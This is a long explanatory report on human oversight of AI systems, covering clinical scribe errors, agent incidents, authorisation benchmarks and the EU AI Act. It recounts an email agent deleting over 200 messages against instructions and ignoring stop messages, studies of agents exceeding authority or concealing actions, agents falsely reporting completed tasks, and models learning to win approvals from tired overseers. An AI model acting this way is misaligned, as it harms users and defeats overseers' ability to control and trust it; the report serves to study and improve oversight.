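The largest trials of scribes were not designed to measure how many errors clinicians catch. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomised 238 doctors in 14 specialties, balancing the groups on burnout and time spent writing notes. Fox and colleagues note that the trial collected reports of errors by survey and did not audit the notes. Another randomised trial found less exhaustion and about 22 minutes less documentation a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. It also found no loss of note quality, which is reassuring but doesn't show how many errors the clinicians caught. Yesil (2026), in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*, describes a review that criticises health systems for measuring users' satisfaction and neglecting safety.

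These benefits still matter, because tired doctors make mistakes too and a doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient. The cardiologists who found "plant care" in a draft also noticed an immediate improvement in eye contact and listening. Patients' ratings are less clear. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no change in patient satisfaction, and only a statistically non-significant rise in how much patients felt heard by the clinicians who used the scribe most.

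Doctors who listen more closely to the patient might oversee the scribe better, because they should remember more of the visit. But typing produces a rough record at the time, and writing a note from scratch forces the doctor to go back over the conversation in a way that reading a finished draft doesn't. A doctor could keep some of that benefit by jotting down the three or four most important points before opening the draft, much as Naaman writes down his thoughts before turning to AI. This would take less than a minute, but these studies did not test it.

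### Notes written by hand

A fair judgement of scribes also has to count the errors in ordinary notes. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six doctors write discharge notes for 50 cases without AI, and then again by editing AI drafts. Three other doctors rated both sets of notes and the unedited drafts without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale for correctness, the notes written without AI scored 4.20, the edited drafts 4.38 and the unedited drafts 4.45. The order was the same for completeness.

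The doctors' editing made the drafts slightly less correct and less complete on average, though it also made them shorter and clearer. Review was still worthwhile, because one draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed this error, but the least experienced left it in.

Six of the AI drafts omitted something. Of the 36 handwritten notes for the same six cases, 21 left out the same item as the AI draft. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the items were unimportant. It could also mean that doctors tend to overlook the same things the model leaves out, in which case a doctor's review would be a poor safeguard against those omissions.

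Results for ambient scribes are less favourable. *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes* reports that 30 blinded raters scored notes by 11 AI scribes lower than notes by 18 clinicians, all written from recordings of the same five visits. But the scribes' notes were unedited, whereas a clinician should correct a scribe's draft before it enters a patient's record. The rating scale's reliability is also doubtful. Fox and colleagues cite an older study using a version of it in which two ratings of the same note hardly agreed (a correlation of 0.07).

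A hospital choosing a scribe needs to know whether signed AI drafts contain more serious errors than the notes its clinicians would otherwise have written. Song's study comes closest to answering this, but the doctors in it worked from written records they could reread.

### What patients can do

Patients have the most to lose from a wrong note but usually have no say in which scribe the clinic buys. They have some control because they can refuse consent. In the trial with 238 doctors, fewer than 10% of patients declined the scribe, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Most may have been happy with it, or some may have found it awkward to refuse a doctor whose help they needed.

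Either way, the patient decides whether to allow the scribe before the note exists. Consent doesn't help them notice, understand or judge an error in the note, because for that they need to see the record.

Patients who read the note have an advantage in checking it, because they were at the consultation and know their own lives better than the doctor does. In one of Fox's consultations, a patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. The patient would know which drug she took. Patients are also well placed to check allergies and family history, and to notice if the symptom that worried them most is missing, but they are less likely to spot a wrongly expanded abbreviation.

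To get a mistake in the record fixed, patients must first open the record and then persuade the clinic to correct it, ideally before another doctor acts on it. Those who are very ill, or who can't read the language of the note, will find this hardest. A person who gets a wrong reply to a message is even less able to catch the mistake. A parent who is told that their child probably has a stomach virus, for example, asked because they didn't know what was wrong.

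Access to records is therefore a useful second check but a poor substitute for the clinician's review. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch, a patients' organisation in England, found such errors. None of the 27 scribes in use there was regulated as a medical device. According to Fox and colleagues, British rules exempt scribes that summarise consultations because a clinician will review the result, which makes that review the main protection, even though it is unmeasured.

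Clinicians could bring patients into that step by reading the main points of the draft aloud before the patient leaves, while both still remember the conversation. The clinician would have to make any correction in the note by hand rather than rely on the recording to capture it. In one of Fox's consultations, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the suggestion, but the note recorded the splint as applied.

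## An agent left in charge of an inbox: noticing and stopping it in time

A scribe's draft waits for a clinician's signature, but an AI agent with access to an email account can delete or send messages while its user is busy elsewhere. The user may have only seconds to stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had difficulty stopping one. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, so she was better prepared than most users.

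### The deletions

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini and took instructions by instant message. She had tried it for weeks on a test inbox, where it worked well enough to gain her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then connected it to her much larger main inbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and ended the instruction with "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026).

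The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes Yue's screenshots, which show her ordering the agent by instant message to stop. It carried on. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a task exceeds that limit, the agent's software condenses the earlier text to make room, a process called compaction. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during compaction, and Dataconomy reports that compaction removed Yue's instruction to wait. The news reports rely on Yue's own posts, so the cause is less certain than the deletions.

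If the explanation is right, she could not have predicted the failure from the agent's weeks of good behaviour. The small inbox probably never filled the model's working memory, so the agent was never at risk of losing the instruction during the trial. The trial was good evidence of how the agent handled small inboxes, but not of how it would handle the large one she was about to give it.

### Three steps that worked and one that didn't

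The loss of the instruction was a silent defect, because nothing looked wrong until the agent acted. Yue noticed the deletions once they began, and she didn't need to know about compaction to understand that the agent was deleting emails without permission. Judging this was easy because she had told the agent not to act. But she couldn't stop the agent from her phone, and succeeded only when she reached the computer.

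Her phone let her send the agent messages, but she needed a way to shut it down. A message saying "stop" works only if the software passes it to the model in the middle of the task and the model then follows it. Shutting down the program on the Mac mini requires neither. In Ihde's terms, she had an alterity relation with the agent when conversation was no use to her. The agent apologised afterwards and promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. That promise was less reassuring than it might have been from a colleague, because the software had apparently just lost an instruction.

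The damage in such a case depends on how fast the agent works and how long it continues:

emails lost = deletions per second × (seconds until the user notices + seconds until the agent stops)

In an invented example, an agent deletes two emails a second. Its user notices after 10 seconds and needs another 90 to reach the computer. By then the agent has deleted 2 × (10 + 90) = 200 emails. A stop button on the user's phone that took five seconds to use would reduce that to 30.

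The hypothesis about background relations was that errors would be harder to notice and to stop. Yue could see her agent deleting her emails, so her experience supports only the part about stopping. However, incidents become public because somebody notices them, so they are a poor guide to how often people fail to notice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its intended scope and took steps to avoid detection or conceal what it had done.

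### Exceeding authority in one run out of five

One inbox can't show how common such behaviour is. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, opens with a very similar story. A user, Emily, asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete, and it archives and deletes some itself. She checks and finds she has lost only promotional emails. Zhang and colleagues still count this as a failure, because Emily had not authorised the agent to archive or delete anything.

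They collected 44 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions and turned these cases into 286 test tasks in areas such as travel, finance and healthcare. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and one or more actions that the instruction did not authorise. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. An agent that posts a reply from the user's account has exceeded its authority, even if it also finds the right fix.

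The researchers tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents took at least one of the listed actions in 19.2% of runs. Across the 24 set-ups, the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. An AI model judged the runs. A person independently labelled 100 of them and agreed with the model on 97.

Zhang and colleagues claim too much about ordinary use when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. They built a pressure to overstep into the tasks, such as a vague instruction, a tempting shortcut or a forged approval, and many everyday tasks probably contain nothing of the kind. However, their count missed any unauthorised action that wasn't on the list. They also deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible. The 19.2% is therefore best understood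 as how often an instruction alone fails to restrain an agent when the task creates pressure to overstep.

Checking whether the agent finished the job would not have revealed the problem, because 19.1% of the 6,327 runs in which the agent completed its task included an unauthorised action, almost exactly the overall rate. Watching for attacks would not have been enough either. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions or a forged approval (17.6%). One such pressure was a large collection of material that could obscure or push out an important early detail, much as Yue's inbox apparently did.

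Having the models reason for longer made no overall difference. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. But the agents decided for themselves when to ask, so those that asked may already have been more cautious. The user was also simulated and instructed to refuse every forbidden action the agent proposed. Real people approve most of the permission prompts they see, including dangerous ones.

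The tests had a five-minute limit, and none used OpenClaw. People use the newest agents for jobs that last days, and the tests can't show whether agents overstep more often as a job goes on that long.

### Watching a browsing agent

A user who watches an agent work has a chance to catch an unwanted action before it is complete. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this using Operator, a browsing agent from OpenAI. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that tricks or pressures people. For example, one site had a pre-ticked box for sharing personal information, and another slipped an extra item into the shopping cart. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight.

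On 10 of the 16 sites, participants avoided the trick more often when supervising than when working alone. They avoided it equally often on four sites and less often on two. The article's text gives the number of improved sites as 14, which must include the ties. Averaged across the sites, the success rate rose from 72% to 85%. Supervision helped most with the pre-ticked box, which 33% of people avoided when working alone and 80% when supervising. All the supervisors avoided buying the extra item, compared with 70% of those who shopped for themselves. Only about 11 people saw each site in each condition, so one person could change a rate by about nine percentage points.

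Operator deserves some of the credit, because when the researchers had tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. At least 91% of supervisors avoided the trick on each of those 11 sites, compared with 25% to 82% on the other five. Most of the failures therefore occurred where Operator had left the decision to a person, although on four of those five sites supervisors still did better than people working alone.

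Supervisors often avoided a trick without recognising it. Many ended the task at the first sign of something unexpected, such as Operator moving on without scrolling through the terms and conditions, before working out what was wrong. This is reasonable when stopping does little harm, though it leaves the task unfinished.

Supervision also narrowed people's attention to what the agent was doing. Participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. One said of the products that Operator had not clicked, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. Supervising this closely also uses up much of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

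The participants watched recordings, which they could pause for as long as they liked, and skipping the rest of a recording counted as stopping the agent. The experiment therefore tested noticing and judgement when stopping the agent always worked. Yue noticed and judged correctly but could not stop the agent until she reached her computer. Supervising a real agent live also requires a quick way to intervene, so the experiment probably makes it look easier than it is.

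### Agents that are always on

Nobody is likely to watch an agent that works all day. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. Meta had released a similar agent, Muse, three weeks earlier. By December 2, Dots were available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

*OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that a Dot sends its owner progress updates and questions. It works on its own computer in the cloud, which the owner can open at any time to see what it is doing. OpenAI also presents Dots as fuzzy, colourful characters that users can name (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). A Dot is therefore in the background for most of the day and becomes a quasi-other when it reports.

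A progress update is the agent's own account of its work. Constellation Research's *Agents of Chaos paper raises agentic AI questions* (2026) summarises a study in which agents sometimes reported completing a task when the state of the computer system showed otherwise. The owner should get better evidence by opening the cloud computer, but has little reason to look right after reading a cheerful update.

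OpenAI uses other safeguards besides updates. When a Dot has no assigned task and is looking for ways to help, it can read the owner's connected apps but can't send messages or change anything. At other times, an automatic check must clear actions that could affect the owner's accounts or share information, and a separate monitoring system can pause or stop the agent. A Dot may also wait for the owner's approval. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his agent prepared the invoice but asked him before sending it. OpenAI still advises users to review important work themselves, which they can do only if they know the work was done.

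### What an absent user needs

Yue was awake and had her phone with her, but a user who is asleep can't read an alert or press a stop button. Limits set in advance are therefore the most important protection in a background relation. Neither Zhang's nor Tang's study tested such limits, but the failures they describe suggest what the limits should look like.

A limit should not depend on the model remembering it. Yue stated hers only in the conversation, and the agent lost it. If she had given the agent permission to read emails but not delete them, it could not have deleted any even after losing her instruction. But tidying an inbox requires deleting emails, so many users will eventually grant that permission. They could still cap deletions, for example by having the email software block any after the first 20 until the user approves more. In the invented example above, this cap would limit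 the loss to 20 emails even if the user slept for eight hours.

Users also need to express limits in terms they understand. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people could set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. These categories describe consequences, so users don't need to know which software tools the agent uses. However, people mostly chose "ask me". If the user is away, the agent either waits for an answer, which delays the task, or goes ahead without one, which leaves the user unprotected.

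Making actions reversible gives people longer to notice a mistake. If deleted emails stay in a bin for 30 days, the user has 30 days to find the missing ones. An email program could similarly hold an agent's outgoing messages for an hour before sending them. Reversibility doesn't protect private information, though. One of the unrequested actions in Yan's experiment was reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Once an agent has passed information like this on to its developer or anyone else, they can't be made to forget it, so limits on private information need to be in place beforehand.

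Alerts are most useful when they come from the affected account. An email service can count deletions whether or not the agent reports them, and could warn the user that 50 messages have disappeared in a minute. Such warnings have to be rare, because a user who gets one for every archived newsletter will soon silence them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a reviewer has to keep up with an agent's decisions and be able to interpret them, and that adding more agents can make both harder.

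The stop control has to work from wherever the user receives the alert. Owners can text their Dots from a phone, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), but Yue could message her agent too, and that didn't stop it. A Dot also runs in the cloud, so its owner can't go to the computer and stop it there, as Yue did with her Mac mini. A reliable control would cut off the agent's access to the account without waiting for the model to read anything, cancel any queued actions, and confirm that the agent has stopped. Users can test the control during a harmless task before they connect an inbox they care about.

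## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: what the law asks of overseers and which designs help

Summer Yue had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop her email agent from her phone. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law with stricter rules for riskier AI systems, lists what people must be able to do when they oversee a "high-risk" system, including using a control to stop it. Article 14 probably wouldn't have covered Yue's agent, and it doesn't yet apply to any system.

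### Five abilities

Article 14 places the main duty on the provider, the organisation that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five abilities that overseers need, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

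| What the overseer must be able to do | Steps of oversight this mainly serves |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | Noticing, understanding |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Noticing, judging |
| Interpret the output correctly | Understanding |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Judging, intervening |
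| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state | Intervening |

The list covers all four steps. The words "safe state" are useful because an agent that stops halfway through reorganising a database could leave it unusable.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. Skitka found that a second crew member made no difference to automation bias, but her pairs worked together, and separate checks may work better. If each of two people independently caught 40% of false matches, together they would catch 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). They would catch fewer if the same resemblance misled them both.

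### High-risk systems and ordinary assistants

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk if its provider intends it for a use on the Act's list. The areas on that list include education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and border management (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Examples include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025).

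A tool sold only for completing sentences, writing code or tidying an inbox would therefore normally fall outside Article 14. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose assistant would count as high-risk if its provider presented it as suitable for almost anything and didn't consistently exclude the listed uses. A line in the terms of service forbidding its use in hiring wouldn't be enough if the advertising showed it sorting job applicants. Even in their final form, the guidelines wouldn't bind the courts.

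A deployer can also bring a system within the rules by changing its purpose. For example, an employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants may take on the provider's duties.

Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to regulated products a year later. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, citing delays in technical standards and national arrangements. Systems on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A CV-screening tool that goes on sale in mid-2027 and whose design never changes significantly could therefore stay outside Article 14 indefinitely.

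### An alert reader of output

Three of the five abilities concern a system's output: staying aware of automation bias towards it, interpreting it and rejecting it. The drafters also singled out systems that give information or recommendations for people to act on. They seem to have pictured someone like a loan officer, who reads a score, considers whether it makes sense and decides what to do. In Ihde's terms, the officer has a hermeneutic relation with the system.

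Monitoring and stopping matter in a background relation too, but Article 14 doesn't specify how soon an overseer must learn of a problem or where the stop button must work. Its wording fits other relations less well. A writer using autocomplete may not think of the finished paragraph as the system's output, and someone confiding in a chatbot may interpret its advice correctly but still judge it too favorably.

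The ability to "remain aware" of automation bias is the weakest protection on the list. Training on automation bias only partly protected Skitka's students, and warnings about biased autocomplete didn't reduce its influence. A provider could therefore inform overseers about automation bias and leave much of the problem in place. The July amendments also softened a separate duty. Providers and deployers must now support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure it.

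Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind set out what overseers should do without addressing whether they realistically can. But Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and the delayed technical standards could make that requirement more specific by having providers plant errors in a trial and report how many the overseers catch. Providers would then have to show that oversight works, as well as that the interface has the right controls.

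### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026, and covers many ordinary assistants. Providers of systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know, from the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty covers genuine two-way exchanges and not systems that work solely in the background. It does not apply when the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

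The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list impersonation, deception and fraud among the risks that disclosure should reduce. This is a sensible reason for the rule, because someone who believes a relative is calling to ask for money needs to know that the caller is a machine.

The Commission also expects disclosure to help people calibrate their trust, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, labelling content as AI-generated did not reduce a chatbot's persuasive effect. In the experiments on sycophancy, labelling advice as coming from an AI didn't make it less influential either.

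Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They compare fluent text to a cloud that looks like a face. People keep seeing the face even though they know it is a cloud, and they may similarly keep responding to a chatbot as if it had a mind even though they know it is a machine. This argument rests on analogy rather than measurement, but it fits Reeves and Nass's finding that people were polite to computers they knew to be machines.

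California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 1, 2026, applies specifically to companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that the chatbot isn't human, and suggest a break.

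Repeating the notice makes sense if users gradually stop thinking about what they are talking to. It will do less for those who know they are talking to a chatbot and are attached to it anyway. The California law also requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. This may protect people better than a reminder, because it doesn't rely on a user in distress to notice that something is wrong.

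Article 50 also requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The Commission counts a review only if someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance, so a spell-check isn't enough. This definition is sensible, but it doesn't cover how many errors the reviewer catches. The doctors who checked drafted replies to patients had relevant knowledge and still missed two-thirds of the errors.

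### Regulating by type of relation

Wellner (2024), in *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation*, proposes a map of AI risks based on Ihde's relations. She is concerned that laws built around lists of applications go out of date. The first draft of the AI Act appeared in April 2021, and lawmakers had to revise it after ChatGPT's release.

Wellner reverses the arrow in Ihde's formulas so that it points at the user, because AI systems also act on people. This answers Ritter's complaint that the arrow never runs from the technology to the human. She then renames each relation.

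| Ihde's relation | Wellner's version | Example | A question for regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Algorithmic bodily relations | Software that infers a person's mood from their typing | What decisions may rest on data from the body? |
| Hermeneutic | Maximum opacity | A news feed that selects and orders stories | What is the logic behind the selection? |
| Alterity | "Her" | A chatbot that steers a customer towards a purchase | What is the conversation for? |
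| Background | Background collection | A platform that offers some workers fewer opportunities | How can people find out how the system treated them? |

The most useful suggestion is Wellner's, who argues that chatbot users should learn the context and purpose of a conversation as well as that they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results support this, because telling people which position the chatbot would argue for roughly halved its effect on their opinions. A disclosure rule based on Wellner's proposal might therefore achieve more than Article 50, at least where the provider has given the chatbot a position to promote.

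The map would be harder to use for assigning legal duties. Wellner places autocomplete under "Her" because accepting or rejecting a suggestion is a little like a dialogue, but later also mentions it under maximum opacity. The experiments on biased autocomplete suggest that autocomplete is closer to embodiment. A provider could reasonably dispute any of these labels, and a person's relation to the product can change during use.

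Regulators could avoid this problem by attaching duties to features. For example, they could require summaries to link to their sources and scheduled tasks to have a remote stop control. Ihde's relations would help regulators decide what to ask about each feature, but companies wouldn't have to argue about which relation a user was in. Wellner's map is mainly about people affected by AI, such as job applicants, and would need additions to cover people who supervise it.

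### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

An overseer may also get worse at the job over time, a concern Mitchell and colleagues summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They take the idea from *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. The more an automated system does, the less its operators practise the task and keep track of what is happening. This leaves them least prepared for the rare, difficult cases in which they most need to take over.

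Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. An agent produces more material than its user can read, and the user is trying to get something done while supervising it. The user therefore relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code which passes its tests is correct. Because these shortcuts usually work, the user spends less time looking for evidence and gradually loses the skills to do so. Newcomers may never acquire those skills.

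The agents may then also get harder to oversee. If a company counts approvals as successes when training its next model, the model may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. Something similar happened when OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to train the flattering version of GPT-4o.

This argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first, that attention declines during a session, fits the fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers. For the second, that skill declines over months or years, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of people using AI to do their work, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Supervising an agent is a different task, and someone who checks its work carefully may keep practising some of the skills that a passive user loses.

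Dissanayake's experiment only partly supports the idea that delegating to agents makes people worse overseers by eroding their skill. Skilled programmers found more silent defects, so losing skill should make oversight worse. But people who often delegated to agents did no worse than others. They may have started out more skilled, and the experiment was small enough to miss a gradual decline. Nobody has settled the question, and doing so would require testing the same people repeatedly over a long period.

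Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. That difference makes adaptation harder but not impossible. In Anthropic's data, experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it nearly twice as often as new users did, which may be a sign that they adapted.

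### Source passages and AI explanations

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies, including two of their own. Few have been tested directly on people overseeing agents. There is better evidence on what to show people when they check an AI system's answers.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 Americans to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each participant judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were plausible but false ones that the researchers had instructed a model to write.

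Participants received one of three kinds of help. One group could read and search the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
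| Answers that participants accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that produced the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant. However, accuracy combines accepting right answers with rejecting wrong ones, and an overseer is there mainly to reject wrong ones. The table makes it possible to estimate how often participants did so. Let *r* be the share of wrong answers they rejected. Accepted right answers count towards both accuracy and acceptance, so they cancel out when one is subtracted from the other:

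accuracy − acceptance = 0.3r − 0.3(1 − r) = 0.6r − 0.3

For the group with AI explanations, this gives r = (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 41%. The same calculation gives about 74% for the group with the full article and 81% for the group with the passages. People who read an AI explanation therefore missed more than half of the wrong answers, though their overall accuracy looked respectable and they were as confident as the other groups.

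Participants worked faster with the passages than with the full article and found errors about as well, but they also rejected more right answers (about 16%, compared with 9%). Three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to confirm an answer, especially one that draws on the whole article. In an exploratory analysis of these more complex answers, participants were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the AI explanation.

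The experiment's design put AI explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes pointed out an error anyway. The result shows the danger of explanations that defend an answer whether or not it is correct, but an honest second checker might do much better. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that give the case for and against an answer, which may reduce overreliance without eliminating it. Their participants were also members of the public with little at stake, and professionals might read more sceptically.

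Even so, the result matters for Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to interpret output with the "tools and methods available". A provider that adds an AI explanation to meet this requirement might make errors harder to catch. Grunde-McLaughlin's redesigned activity record similarly made people more confident without helping them catch more wrong answers. Links to source passages look like a better default, as they would have been for the tenant reading a summary of her lease. They add some reading time and cause some false alarms, and they don't help when the source is missing or wrong.

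### Deliberate friction and deciding first

A well-placed obstacle can make users think, though designers usually try to remove anything that slows them down. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) cites research in which people relied less on AI when they saw several responses instead of one, though this gives the user more to read. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking the user a question before a high-stakes approval, such as what assumption the approval rests on. They also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a company that adds these obstacles may lose customers to competitors.

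Friction also has to be rare. If a question about assumptions appeared 50 times a day, people would probably click through it as they do with permission prompts. Automated checks that clear harmless actions can reduce the number of interruptions.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer should reduce anchoring, because the person then has their own answer to compare with the AI's. This protection seems limited, because the people who judged faces alongside a biased AI sometimes switched to its answer even though they had decided first. But that experiment didn't include a group who saw the AI's answer first, so we don't know whether, or how much, deciding first helped.

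This remedy also removes much of the time saved by using AI. A doctor can form a diagnosis before opening a drafted reply, but few people would want to write a whole program before seeing the agent's version. A quicker approach is to first write down one thing that must be true of the result, such as what the total should be after a refund. This suggestion is untested, though programmers routinely write tests before code for a similar reason.

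### Breaks, practice and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work. These measures should help if the problem is fatigue, but fatigue explained only a small part of the failure in Anthropic's test. With rotation, each new overseer also has to find out what the agent has been doing, and may miss a problem that depends on something the previous overseer saw.

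Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve skill over a longer period. This is plausible, but the evidence that skilled programmers find more defects doesn't show how much practice they would need to stay skilled. If a firm set aside half a day every two weeks, it would lose 5% of its working time, plus whatever its staff would have gained from using AI during those hours. It would bear these losses immediately, but might benefit only when an agent failed in an unusual way.

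Another remedy is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the overseer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues would give an overseer who misses one a break, a different task or retraining. Overseers could also learn from planted errors what they are missing. Dissanayake's participants fixed more silent defects after learning how their first solutions had performed, although practice could explain the improvement. Planting errors regularly would also make real ones less surprising, because an overseer's suspicions would more often turn out to be right.

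Employers could misuse the results to judge or punish staff. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without overseeing better. The planted errors must also be harmless if someone approves them, as they were in Anthropic's test.

Most of these measures need an organisation to run them. Someone who uses an agent at home is also its only overseer, and can't rotate with a colleague or hand approval to someone who doesn't benefit from the task. Home users therefore depend more on the provider's design than employees do, but Article 14 doesn't cover most of the assistants they use.

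### Interfaces that look less like a person

Designers could also make AI systems seem less human, for example by removing the word "I" or expressions of sympathy. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 papers on human-like behaviour in AI systems. Eleven proposed changes to the systems' output, but only five of those tested whether the changes made the output seem less human.

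They also asked 350 people to rewrite examples of AI output to be less human-like. At least one participant found human-like qualities in about 80% of the examples. Some noticed them in long answers that considered many aspects of a question, or even in the phrase "Confidence: 100%". Deleting a few pronouns is therefore unlikely to make people treat a chatbot as a tool, and removing statements of uncertainty could take away information that users need.

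So and colleagues propose redesigning the whole interface. They point out that chat windows imitate messaging apps, and that in January 2026 Claude's warning about mistakes appeared in the smallest type on the screen. Their designs would expose the data, labour and energy behind a model, for example through animations that play while it prepares an answer. They haven't tested these designs, and accept that the changes may add friction and make the system harder to understand.

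An animation about training data might remind someone that a chatbot isn't a person, but it wouldn't reveal that a summary had left out an exception in a lease. In the experiments on sycophancy, people were just as susceptible to flattering advice when its tone was neutral and machine-like as when it was warm. A less human interface could even remove a useful signal, because users noticed the GPT-4o update partly by thinking of ChatGPT as a character whose manner had changed. Designers should therefore test whether a new interface helps people catch more errors, not only whether it seems less human to them.
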